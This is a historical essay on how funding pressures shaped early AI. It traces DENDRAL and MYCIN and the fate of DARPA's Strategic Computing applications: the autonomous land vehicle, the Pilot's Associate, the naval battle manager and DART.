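IBM and other companies continued speech research after DARPA stopped funding it, so technical obstacles alone cannot explain the cancellation. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon under the DARPA programme, joined IBM and built a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. Their company, Dragon Systems, began selling a general-purpose program for continuous dictation in 1997. Heilmeier had wanted users within a few years, but the research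 took more than twenty to reach a mass market.

### How DENDRAL identified molecules

Expert systems suited the new demands much better. The first important one, DENDRAL, began at Stanford in 1965 under the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, who had trained as a philosopher. It helped chemists work out a molecule's structure using data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses.

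A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind but not how they are connected. The formula C<sub>4</sub>H<sub>10</sub>O, for example, fits four alcohols and three ethers. DENDRAL used rules from expert chemists to infer from the spectrum which groups of atoms were likely to be present. If the evidence ruled out an alcohol, only the three ethers remained. The program then generated the structures that were still possible, predicted the spectrum of each and compared the predictions with the real spectrum. For larger molecules, which can have thousands or millions of possible structures, these early exclusions kept the search manageable.

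The program listed candidate structures, with the most plausible first. Lighthill called it an excellent example of successful automation and credited its careful use of detailed chemical knowledge. The National Research Council reports that the program rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of compounds, though it took almost ten years to develop.

### A MYCIN rule at work

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began in 1972, applied a similar approach to infections. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism takes up the purple Gram stain, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

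Like STRIPS, MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions named one, and found the rule above. It then tried to establish the three conditions, either by applying other rules or by asking the doctor. Suppose the laboratory is certain about the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure that the organism grows in chains. MYCIN takes the weakest of the three conditions and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

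0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Suppose that another rule, perhaps based on where in the body the sample came from, supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4. MYCIN does not simply add the two numbers, because several weak clues could then add up to more than certainty. The second clue closes 0.4 of the gap that remains between 0.56 and 1:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74

These numbers were not true probabilities, but they let the program rank the possible organisms and suggest drugs to cover the likely ones.

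MYCIN's designers also kept the medical rules separate from the program that applied them, now called an inference engine, so other researchers could replace them with rules about a different subject. The version without the medical rules, EMYCIN, became a model for the commercial expert systems of the 1980s. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, showed users how MYCIN had reached its conclusions and made the rules easier to change.

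### Whether funders wanted tools or wanted results

NASA gave DENDRAL an early grant because it expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. Chemical analysis there would have to run far from any chemist, so NASA had reason to want a program that could work autonomously. ARPA later supported the work too. MYCIN relied mainly on federal health grants. A health agency had an obvious reason to want an adviser for doctors, and this probably influenced MYCIN's design.

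Expert systems predated Heilmeier's demands for usable results, but those demands rewarded them. DENDRAL was ten years old when he arrived, and MYCIN was three. He wanted progress in sonar, and by April 1975 Licklider was investing in HASP, which applied Feigenbaum's approach to underwater sound.

The best evidence that somebody preferred tools for their own sake is SRI's consultant, which did not yet exist and so could not have been chosen for its record. Most of the other evidence suggests that funders wanted results of any kind, rather than tools in particular. Pentagon officials were asking for intelligent weapons. Lighthill praised an aircraft that landed itself, and he treated machine translation, which only produces text for people to read, as the most notorious failure in AI. DARPA ended its speech programme even though speech understanding can serve a tool as well as an agent.

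Expert systems therefore rose mainly because they worked, which was much easier for a tool than for an autonomous agent. A chemist could use DENDRAL's list even if the right structure came third, and a doctor could ignore a bad suggestion from MYCIN. Nobody could correct the landing system's mistakes, so the regulator wanted fewer than one failure in ten million landings. An adviser can be far less reliable than an agent doing comparable work and still be useful, so funders who demand usable results within a few years will tend to get advisers, whether or not they prefer them.

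## How Strategic Computing chose a vehicle, a cockpit aid and a battle planner, 1981–1983

Kahn agreed to head IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget grow. The budget had stagnated under Heilmeier, and the federal government's share of American spending on computer research had fallen from about two-thirds in the 1950s to 15 per cent. By 1982 IPTO had $82 million a year, but Kahn wanted far more. According to Roland and Shiman, he believed that large advances were within reach in microelectronics, AI and computer architecture, especially in machines with many processors working at once. Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation computer project in October 1981 gave him another argument for more money.

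Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981, at the start of President Reagan's military build-up. He later recalled in *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993) that the administration meant to double the defence budget and "spend the Soviets into the ground". Cooper asked his staff for new ideas, and Kahn proposed a large computing programme. The two men then visited universities and companies to find out what people there thought of the proposal. Researchers welcomed it, but Cooper thought the companies had "no vision" and concluded that DARPA itself would have to push new research into industry.

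### Three drafts of one programme

Kahn wrote the first draft in September 1982 and a second in May 1983. The final plan appeared on 28 October 1983.

| Draft | Duration and cost | AI topics | Military applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Six years, $648–730 million | 16 | Mostly left to a later programme |
| May 1983 | Ten years in two phases, $689 million for the first | 12 | Pilot's assistant, battle manager and underwater vehicle, mainly in the second phase |
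| October 1983 | Ten years, about $600 million for the first five | 4 | Pilot's associate, battle manager and land vehicle, directing the research from the start |

In the first draft, Kahn used "generic applications" to mean AI software that many users could adapt, such as programs for understanding speech or images. He expected only one or two specific military uses to get properly under way within six years. His examples included interpreting photographs, combining data from several sources, scheduling, assisting a pilot and robotics. Most were tools, and only robotics clearly pointed towards an agent.

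Cooper described the idea privately to influential members of Congress and their aides. They liked it but advised him that he needed a clear, hard-hitting proposal to request $600 million or $700 million on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. Cooper thought the phrase "technology base" meant little to people outside computing, who would want to know what new abilities a commander in the field would gain, and by when.

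Kahn's second draft moved closer to what Cooper wanted. It named three applications and set numerical targets for the research, but it gave applications only $130.5 million of the first phase's $689 million. Cooper was still not satisfied. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery in the late summer of 1983, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined IPTO from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, to rewrite the plan. She and a small team did so in a contractor's offices, away from DARPA. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetables Cooper wanted, on condition that the document named no author.

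### Whether Congress needed the applications

Historians differ on how firm the pressure from Congress was. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that Congress made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Roland and Shiman describe weaker pressure, in the form of advice that Cooper collected in private and then used against Kahn's drafts. But they also report that in April 1983, six months before the final plan, Anthony Battista of the House Armed Services Committee staff told Cooper that $50 million was too little for the first year. Battista was worried about Japanese competition and wanted DARPA to spend substantially more.

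Some people in Congress might therefore have funded a vaguer programme. Nobody tested this, because Cooper never asked for money on Kahn's terms. Congress approved Strategic Computing in the defence appropriations act that Reagan signed on 8 December 1983.

According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper also wanted applications to steer IPTO's research money in a direction he could explain to politicians. The applications were also meant to appeal to the armed services, which DARPA needed to take over the results. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* notes that the services had little patience for research without a foreseeable use in major weapons systems.

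*Computing, research, and war* (Beusmans and Wieckert, 1989) argues that the American military did not tie AI research to specific objectives and products until the 1980s. Heilmeier's orders of 1975 suggest that this began earlier, but Cooper tied AI to named products on a much larger scale.

### Where the money would go

The October 1983 plan divided the first three years' money as follows, in millions of dollars.

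| Category | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 | 48 | 16% |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 | 159 | 54% |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 | 79 | 27% |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3% |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 | 295 | 100% |

Infrastructure meant shared resources such as networks, research computers and services for making experimental chips. DARPA had not yet divided the roughly $305 million that remained for 1987 and 1988 from the five-year estimate of about $600 million. It expected spending on applications to rise quickly in the late 1980s and peak near the end of the programme.

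Applications received 16 per cent of the money in these three years, slightly less than the 19 per cent in Kahn's May draft. Their share would probably have grown later, but at first Cooper's version moved no money from research to applications. The research budget remained large, but the applications now determined how researchers would use it. A vision group, for example, would have to work on recognising roads and obstacles because the vehicle needed to do so.

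DARPA planned to have companies build the applications using university research. It would award most hardware and software contracts by competition, but for the most advanced AI work it would choose researchers directly on expert advice, much as IPTO had always done.

### From an agent to a tool

The three applications differed greatly in how much they left to people. DARPA classed the autonomous land vehicle among "true robotic devices", which could sense their surroundings, make plans and start actions. It would "accept high-level goal statements or task descriptions". In the main example, someone would give a reconnaissance vehicle a destination up to 50 kilometres away across country and limits on its route. The vehicle would plan a path from a digital map, drive at up to 60 kilometres an hour, use landmarks to correct its estimate of its position, and change the plan when it met something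 unexpected. On arrival it would identify and report targets. Shakey had done much the same job indoors, far more slowly. DARPA also listed resupply, ammunition handling and weapons delivery as possible missions.

The pilot's associate combined a tool with a limited agent. DARPA described its purpose as "not replacing but complementing the pilot". It would monitor the aircraft's systems, warn of developing faults and offer tactical knowledge gathered from experienced pilots, communicating by speech and pictures. It would also do routine jobs and, "when prearranged", start actions on its own. If enemy fire damaged a wing, the associate might immediately reset the controls to the sensitivity its pilot preferred. The pilot would have chosen that response earlier, perhaps on the ground, and the system would only have to detect when the agreed conditions had arisen.

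The battle management system, for the commander of a group of ships around an aircraft carrier, was closest to a pure tool. It would work in this order:

1. Display the positions of both sides' forces, the weather and other information.
2. Suggest what the enemy might intend, rank the possibilities and explain the ranking.
3. Generate possible courses of action.
4. Run a fast simulation of each one and compare the likely outcomes, considering the safety of its own side, damage to the enemy and the rules of engagement.
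5. Wait for the commander to choose.
6. Write the operation plan for the chosen course, send it out and compare events with the simulation.

The commander would still make the central decision, but from options that the machine had generated and scored. The system would also take a small action itself, distributing the orders in step 6.

### How DARPA selected the three

The plan included eight selection criteria. An application, or the set of applications, had to:

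- provide a major increase in military capability in realistic combat
- demand ambitious but feasible progress in at least one AI function
- produce new engineering knowledge in areas such as planning, learning and navigation
- test the technology at a realistic scale, since methods that work in a laboratory may fail on larger problems
- serve as a stable, accessible and visible place for experiments
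- draw on equipment and experienced staff from an existing military programme
- involve the Army, Navy and Air Force
- offer a good chance of transfer to the services.

None of the criteria concerned how much a system should decide for itself. The mix of agent and tool came from other aims, such as giving each service something it might want. The vehicle was for the Army, the pilot's associate for the Air Force and the battle manager for the Navy. The Navy project also met the criterion of using existing resources, because DARPA was already working with the Navy on expert systems aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*. DARPA said it might still replace the land vehicle with an underwater one, or the naval planner with one for land forces.

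The criterion about demanding progress did favour an agent for vision research. A driverless vehicle must form an accurate enough picture of the ground ahead before reaching it, with no analyst to check for errors. Funders who want usable results soon have reason to choose advisers, as the 1970s had suggested. A funder who wants to force a technology forward may prefer an agent, because no person is there to make up for its weaknesses.

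### How far the targets exceeded the computers of 1983

DARPA's planners scaled up from laboratory experiments to estimate how many rules the vehicle's navigation program would need and how fast it would have to "fire" them. Firing a rule meant checking it against the current situation and responding.

| Requirement | Vehicle's target | Available in 1983 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | 6,500 | 2,000 on average | About 3 times |
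| Rule firings per second | 7,000 | 50–100 | 70–140 times |
| Instructions per second for vision | 10–100 billion | 30–40 million | About 250–3,300 times |

The smallest gap in each range compares the lowest target with the best existing performance, and the largest gap does the opposite:

7,000 ÷ 100 = 70 and 7,000 ÷ 50 = 140

10 billion ÷ 40 million = 250 and 100 billion ÷ 30 million ≈ 3,300

A single rule firing could take tens of thousands of instructions. Even at 10,000 each, 7,000 firings a second would need 70 million instructions a second, about twice what the most powerful conventional computer could manage. That figure did not include the vehicle's image processing.

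An existing university robot, the experimental "corridor rover", needed 15 minutes of computing to see its way along each metre of a corridor. To guide the land vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour, or almost 17 metres a second, the same vision program would have had to run about 15,000 times faster, and roads and open country are harder to interpret than corridors.

Conventional computers, which carried out one instruction at a time on a single processor, were getting faster by at most 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, a 250-fold improvement would take about 21 years and a 3,300-fold improvement about 31, but the programme had only ten years. The plan therefore depended on parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. Most of the parallel machines that companies had built so far contained only a few processors. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic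 feet, weigh no more than 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power.

The battle manager was a tool, but it was no easier to build than the vehicle. Its expert systems would need some 20,000 rules, three times as many as the vehicle's, and 10 billion instructions a second. Understanding ordinary language would take about another billion instructions a second. Writing 20,000 rules at the rate quoted for MYCIN would take about 840 person-years. DARPA's planners recognised that extracting knowledge from experts was the slowest part of building expert systems, and hoped to automate some of the work.

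Faster computers would help only if the methods worked outside the laboratory. The planners acknowledged that vision programs could recognise objects only in very restricted settings, and that DARPA would need new techniques to deal with shadows and partly hidden objects. Roland and Shiman identify another weakness in the plan, which did not explain how to coordinate the applications with the research. The companies building the applications had to start designing them before the research results existed. They could use technology already on the market, but then the applications would do little to advance research, or they could wait for breakthroughs whose timing and form nobody could predict.

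Two members of a Defense Science Board panel shared some of these doubts. Cooper and his superior, Richard DeLauer, had commissioned the panel to study military uses of the technology, and it endorsed DARPA's applications in December 1984. But Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favoured the "glamorous and speculative" over work that engineers could actually do. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, said the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than computing power.

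### Sixteen AI topics become four

The three applications gave DARPA a simple way to choose AI topics, by asking whether one of the systems needed them. Kahn's first list had ranged from shared databases and message handling to image understanding and tools for acquiring knowledge. His second list had twelve topics. He thought researchers could develop seven of them, including vision, speech and navigation, as general software, but that the other five, including planning and reasoning, would depend more on the application.

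The final plan kept four topics as general research programmes:

- Vision served the vehicle, which had to find roads, obstacles and landmarks.
- Speech recognition served the pilot, who had little time to press buttons, and later the naval commander.
- Natural language understanding served the battle manager, whose users would ask questions in ordinary English.
- Expert systems served all three.

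Each topic had dated targets. Speech programs were to recognise 100 words from one known speaker amid severe noise by 1986. By 1992, they were to recognise 10,000 words in natural sentences from any speaker, in quieter conditions. Lawrence Roberts had wanted a 10,000-word vocabulary in 1971. Vision programs were to recognise simple terrain by 1986 and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992.

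DARPA kept some of the other topics, moving planning and reasoning into the applications, where engineers would develop them for one vehicle or one fleet and then try to generalise the results. This made the programme less likely to produce a general planner, which any future agent would need. But the shorter list did not clearly favour tools or agents. Speech and language mainly helped people use a machine, vision mainly helped a machine work without people, and expert systems could do either.

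### The objection to automated decisions

The applications that helped the programme win support also attracted its best-known critics. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's Palo Alto centre, where members shared their worries about computers and nuclear war. It became a formal organisation in March 1983. According to Roland and Shiman, its members feared that the research would lead to "killer robots" no matter what each researcher was working on. They asked whether the reconnaissance vehicle would become a robot tank, who would write its rules for opening fire, and how it would recognise friendly troops or children.

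Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman set out the group's case in an article that Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They objected to automated decision-making in critical situations, not to the technology base or to military projects as such. DARPA argued that the military needed more intelligent computers because battles were becoming too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers. The critics replied that unpredictable events were what computers handled worst. A person giving a friend directions does not have to mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend has common sense. Expert systems had less of it than a small child, and nobody knew how to write it down as rules.

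The critics' main evidence came from missile warning systems, which had raised false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had loaded by mistake. People had always had enough time to notice the error, but the critics feared that faster automated systems would remove that time. This argument applies most strongly to agents, but it also applies to a tool whose user has only seconds to accept or reject its advice.

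The critics could support their case by quoting DARPA's plan, which said that defence against nuclear missiles would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. That passage gave an example of future needs and did not describe any of the three applications. But Reagan had announced his Strategic Defense Initiative to shoot down missiles only seven months earlier, and many people assumed that the two programmes were connected.

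Roland and Shiman's account of the dispute contains no direct reply from DARPA on autonomous weapons. DARPA came closest in April 1984, when Cooper appeared before a Senate committee to discuss missile defence. Senators asked whether a computer might have to order an attack before anyone could reach the president, and Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said the answer had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme. Ornstein and his colleagues took the remark as proof that officials had too much faith in computers, though Cooper privately doubted that missile defence would work.

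The critics' opposition made Strategic Computing more credible inside the Pentagon, because many officers liked the idea of fighting machines. Cooper transferred DARPA's missile-defence research to the new organisation responsible for Reagan's plan, but he said he did so because he did not expect it to succeed in his lifetime. The land vehicle stayed in the programme. The 1983 plan included weapons delivery in its description of the vehicle but did not specify who would authorise an attack.

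## The fate of the three Strategic Computing applications, 1984–1993

In August 1984 DARPA chose the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the autonomous land vehicle. The contract paid $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option for two more years at $6 million. The company had experience with remotely operated vehicles and a suitable test site near Denver. The University of Maryland, which already had a working vision program, supplied the first software for finding the road.

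Kahn preferred an underwater vehicle, which would meet few obstacles, but the Navy already had secret research of that kind, so he reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle for the Army. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA engineer in charge of the project, at first wanted the vehicle to walk. To set the milestones, he asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and they and Kelly compromised on a schedule that he still found too easy and they found too hard.

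The vision research meant for the vehicle started late. DARPA signed the first research contract in January 1985 and the last well into 1986. It also added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first planned one, perhaps to have something to show at congressional budget hearings. Martin therefore relied mostly on parts it could buy immediately.

### From camera images to a road model

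The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, about 4.3 metres long and 3 metres high, with a diesel engine and one colour video camera. In May 1985 it had to follow the middle of a paved road for about a kilometre. Its computers repeated these steps as it drove:

1. The camera sent separate red, green and blue images to an image processor, which combined them to make the features of the scene clearer.
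2. Maryland's program traced the edges of the road in the combined image.
3. From the two edges, the software calculated a series of points along the centre of the road and placed them on a three-dimensional grid. This list of points was the "scene model".
4. A second program compared the new model with earlier ones. If they disagreed too much, it rejected the new model and made a substitute from stored data.
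5. The same program turned the model into a path for the vehicle.
6. A control program used a gyroscopic compass and odometers to work out where the vehicle actually was, compared this with the path, and adjusted the steering, engine and brakes.

The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour, a slow walking pace. DARPA claimed this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The vehicle drove 870 metres, about 86 per cent of the course, under visual control; the rules required 75 per cent. It produced 238 scene models, roughly one every four and a half seconds. It could reach the end of the stretch covered by one model before the next was ready, so part of each path was a guess.

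### Four programs for one road

The second demonstration, in November 1985, was harder. The vehicle had to reach 10 kilometres an hour on a straight road, take a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn round and drive back. This time it could not use substitute models. Martin added a laser scanner that measured the distance to the ground and to objects ahead. The vehicle passed, though it often behaved erratically.

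Small changes in the surroundings could make the vision software fail. It could tell pavement from the dirt beside it unless other vehicles had tracked dirt onto the road. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, and low autumn sunlight glittering on pebbles in the road also caused problems. Maryland's researchers wrote one road-following program after another, and each had a different weakness.

| Program | Approach | Weakness |
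|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point | Worked well in the laboratory | Sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself |
| Flat earth | Assumed that the road was perfectly flat | Inaccurate, and usable only on level ground |
| Hill and dale | Modelled the road in three dimensions | Failed on curves |
| Zero bank | Could also handle curves | Too slow for the vehicle's computers |

Some simple geometry shows why the flat-earth assumption was risky. Suppose that the camera is 3 metres above the ground and detects the edge of the road 10 degrees below the horizontal. If the ground is flat, the distance to that point is:

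3 ÷ tan 10° ≈ 17 metres

If the road has risen by 1 metre, the camera is only 2 metres above that point, and the true distance is:

2 ÷ tan 10° ≈ 11 metres

The program would place the edge of the road almost 6 metres too far away, so the vehicle might start to turn too late. But the assumption saved a lot of computing, which mattered to a company with a demonstration every few months.

### Demonstrations crowd out research

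DARPA had intended the vehicle to combine new technologies, let researchers test their software outdoors, and meet its milestones in public. The last purpose came to dominate. Kelly invited the press to watch, and the vehicle became the programme's showpiece. In the two months before one demonstration, Martin ran more than 400 tests. This left little time for university researchers, whose experimental programs might fail and would not help meet the next milestone. Their software also needed a lot of extra work to run on Martin's computers.

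The company also chose software that would pass the next test. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, and the contractor could not even test it in a car park. Chuck Thorpe, who worked on road-following at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that engineering and demonstrations would displace the scientific goals of Strategic Computing.

Relations improved in 1986, once Martin's engineers had learned how hard the problem was and wanted help. Carnegie Mellon gave them software for planning paths and detecting obstacles. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle drove across open country, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route it chose using a digital map and its sensors. Roland and Shiman call this the first such drive by any autonomous vehicle. The 1983 plan had called for a speed of 60 kilometres an hour. At the November demonstration the vehicle averaged 14 on a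 road, with a top speed of 20, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8.

A panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Denver the next day. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through a demonstration. Kanade's university had a rival vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge, but Martin's engineers had openly chosen the narrow focus he objected to. After the first demonstration, they concluded that they had wasted too much time on work not needed to prove the concept.

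On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers. Few researchers came, and most of those who did wanted images from its sensors to take back to their laboratories. The project had already cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would need another $3–4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles and had shown little interest from the beginning. One officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white, though it was only an experimental machine. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

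### NavLab and a network that learned to steer

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle grew out of the same worries. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research until 1985, had doubted from the start that Martin would have time to test new ideas, and he wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. In May 1985 Carnegie Mellon offered to build two vehicles for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the order to one, a converted Chevrolet van called NavLab. It carried its own computers and had room for graduate students, who could correct a program on the spot.

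NavLab had no speed targets. In early tests it moved at 10 centimetres a second, which gave its computers time to run slower, more accurate methods. The researchers assumed faster computers would come later.

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, found a different solution. His 1988 system, ALVINN, used a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Maryland's programmers had written explicit methods for finding the edges of a road. Pomerleau wrote no such methods and instead trained a three-layer network on about 1,200 simulated road images. Whenever the network gave the wrong steering direction for an image, the training procedure slightly changed the strengths of its connections to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network could steer on roads that were not in its training images.

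At first ALVINN drove about as well as Carnegie Mellon's hand-written programs, according to Gilliam's essay for the Good Science Project. Thorpe recalled that by 1990 it was ready for the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 Pomerleau and another student took a later NavLab from Washington to San Diego, and its computer steered for 98 per cent of the way. The software for that trip, RALPH, combined ideas from ALVINN with an explicit model of the road. It could not handle fresh asphalt without painted lines at night in Kansas.

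Strategic Computing's planners expected vision to improve through expert systems and parallel computers, and they largely ignored neural networks. The most successful driving method to come out of the work nevertheless used a neural network, which the planners had not asked for. Military interest in robot vehicles revived after the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army helped pay for a new autonomous ground vehicle programme that DARPA started in 1992.

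### Five expert systems in a cockpit

Unlike the land vehicle, the Pilot's Associate had an enthusiastic user. Air Force scientists in Ohio planned most of the project and supervised the work, with advice from experienced aircrew. In February 1986 DARPA selected two teams, one led by Lockheed ($13.2 million) and the other by McDonnell Aircraft ($8.8 million). Each company paid half the cost of its own work because it hoped the project would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

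Early studies had divided the job among five expert systems:

- Mission planning prepared the route and revised it during the flight.
- Systems status watched the aircraft for faults.
- Situation assessment interpreted what was happening around the aircraft.
- Tactics proposed ways to attack or escape.
- The pilot interface chose what to show the pilot and interpreted commands.

When Lockheed's engineers connected their five systems, the pilot received conflicting advice. The systems exchanged data correctly, but each was working towards a different goal. In a hypothetical case, the mission planner might recommend holding course to save fuel while the tactics system recommended a sharp turn to avoid a missile. Each recommendation could be correct for its system's goal.

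The engineers' solution was a "plan and goal graph", a shared map of the pilot's possible goals and the ways to achieve them. In the imaginary case, the goal "survive the attack" would connect to several plans, such as turning away or releasing flares, and each plan to the actions it required. If the pilot banked hard and reached for the flares, the software could trace those actions back to the goal. All five systems would then work on escaping and postpone the fuel-saving advice. The pilot, who had no time to type, did not have to announce the change of plan.

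In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computers needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. This was no surprise, since the engineers had not used the fastest machines available and expected parallel computers to be ready by about 1990. McDonnell's team performed poorly.

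Accounts differ on what happened next. Gilliam writes that the Air Force was so pleased that it chose to move towards a system that could fly within three years. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA ordered the change, to the dismay of the people doing the work. Their account is more convincing because it draws on Carl Lizza, who managed the project for the Air Force and said the team lost its freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". DARPA wanted results, and a presidential commission had recently urged it to build more prototypes of usable products.

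Under this pressure Lockheed returned to safer technology. Officials called the final demonstration, in June 1992, an "unqualified success", but Lizza considered the project a failure and wrote that the displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". Besides its problems with speed, the software could not reliably recognise an enemy aircraft's manoeuvre and predict where the two aircraft would end up. No version had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

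### A planning room at Pearl Harbor

The naval battle manager became two projects, one on land and one at sea. For the land project, DARPA and the Navy set up a test bed near the Pacific Fleet's operations centre at Pearl Harbor. It received the same information as the headquarters, but the engineers isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Naval officers tried each version on their everyday problems and told the developers what to change.

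This project also had five expert systems. The first monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped assign them to tasks. The others would compare American and enemy forces, simulate campaigns, write operation plans and help develop strategy. Work on the ship-assignment system began in 1984, and the Navy installed a prototype in June 1986. Staff could question it in ordinary English, using a language program that recognised about 5,000 words, including naval terms and ship names.

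By 1987 the system took 90 minutes to do tasks that usually took the staff 15 hours. This figure measures only speed, not the quality of the plans. Stronger evidence of the system's value is that the Navy was by then routinely using it with real data to monitor its Pacific ships.

The second project put an expert system aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* to identify threats and recommend responses. Many of the facts it needed were secret, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers who developed it neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They invented data that they hoped resembled the real data and sent the Navy a new version twice a year. The Navy added the secret information and removed it before returning the program. The system was too slow to keep up with events, but after exercises in May 1986 the Navy judged it useful and took an improved version on a six-month voyage.

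Even this success fell well short of the 1983 plan. The part that succeeded first mostly kept track of ships and matched them to jobs. Work on simulating campaigns, writing operation plans and developing strategy did not begin until 1988. Roland and Shiman credit battle management with eventually giving the Navy two useful expert systems.

### DART and the claim that it repaid everything

The best-known success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), came later and was not one of the original three applications. It checked whether a plan for moving troops and supplies could work. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack wrote *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992) under a contract from the DARPA office that had replaced IPTO in 1986. Roland and Shiman count DART among the later Strategic Computing applications, but Fikes and Garvey, in *Knowledge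 Representation and Reasoning* (2020), assign it to a planning programme that DARPA and an Air Force laboratory set up afterwards.

People wrote the plans, and DART tested them against information about ports, ships and aircraft. For example, a plan might send 12,000 tonnes of equipment through a port in four days when the port can unload only 2,000 tonnes a day. A program like DART would show that the job needs at least six days, and the planners would decide whether to delay some of the cargo or send it elsewhere. DART cut the time for such checks from four days to a few hours, according to a DARPA figure that Fikes and Garvey repeat. The military used it during the 1991 Gulf War. Fikes and Garvey call this the first major operational use of AI by the military, though the staff at Pearl Harbor may have used AI in operations earlier.

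Many accounts add that DART saved enough in that one war to repay the government's spending on AI. The claim comes in several sizes:

- In Roland and Shiman's version, DART "is said to have" justified all the AI spending of Strategic Computing.
- A common version has it covering everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years.
- A US Department of Commerce report from the first half of the 1990s extended this to all federal spending on AI and expert systems over 30 years.

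These sums are very different. Strategic Computing spent about $20 million a year on general AI research in 1986 and 1987. At that rate, ten years would cost roughly $200 million. The other versions cover three times as many years, and the largest includes every other federal agency. None comes with a calculation, which would require estimating what the deployment would have cost without DART and how much of the difference was due to the program rather than to the planners using it. Fikes and Garvey say only that the savings were significant. DART clearly saved time, but the claim that it paid for decades of research is unproven.

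### Jacob Schwartz cuts the AI budget

By the time the applications were producing results, DARPA was losing interest in AI. A December 1985 law forced cuts across the federal government, and between January and July 1986 the agency's computing budget fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. Those cuts affected computer hardware more than AI. But in the autumn of 1987, Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office and targeted AI in particular.

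Schwartz thought most of DARPA's managers behaved like swimmers, who choose a destination and struggle towards it regardless of the current. He wanted to be a surfer and wait for a wave, meaning a technology already moving fast enough for a small push from DARPA to matter. He believed AI was possible in principle, but he compared the effort to rowing to the Moon. He thought the field lacked both computing power and basic ideas, and that more money would not supply the ideas.

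Spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz put most of the money he could free into parallel computing. Within AI, he raised the budgets for speech recognition and NavLab and began funding neural network research. He also spared a battle planner for the Army, partly because the Army liked it so much.

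DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and the program's budget line disappeared in 1993. Pentagon accounts, which Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request, show total spending of almost exactly $1 billion over eleven years.

### Technology, users or management

Roland and Shiman conclude that "the program went where the technology allowed it to go". The planning tools worked because expert systems suited planning, while the land vehicle could not do what DARPA had promised because computer vision did not improve enough. Others might emphasise users, since the Navy wanted its planning tools and the Army did not want its vehicle, or management, since the Navy project was better organised. Comparing the projects helps to separate these explanations.

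| Project | Time for an answer | Support from the user | How users or engineers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor planner | Hours | Strong | On live data, beside the staff | In routine use by 1987 |
| DART | Hours | Strong | On military transport plans | In use in the 1991 war |
| Pilot's Associate | Seconds | Strong | In a simulated cockpit | Never entered service |
| Land vehicle | Seconds or less | Weak | In public demonstrations | Cancelled in 1988 |

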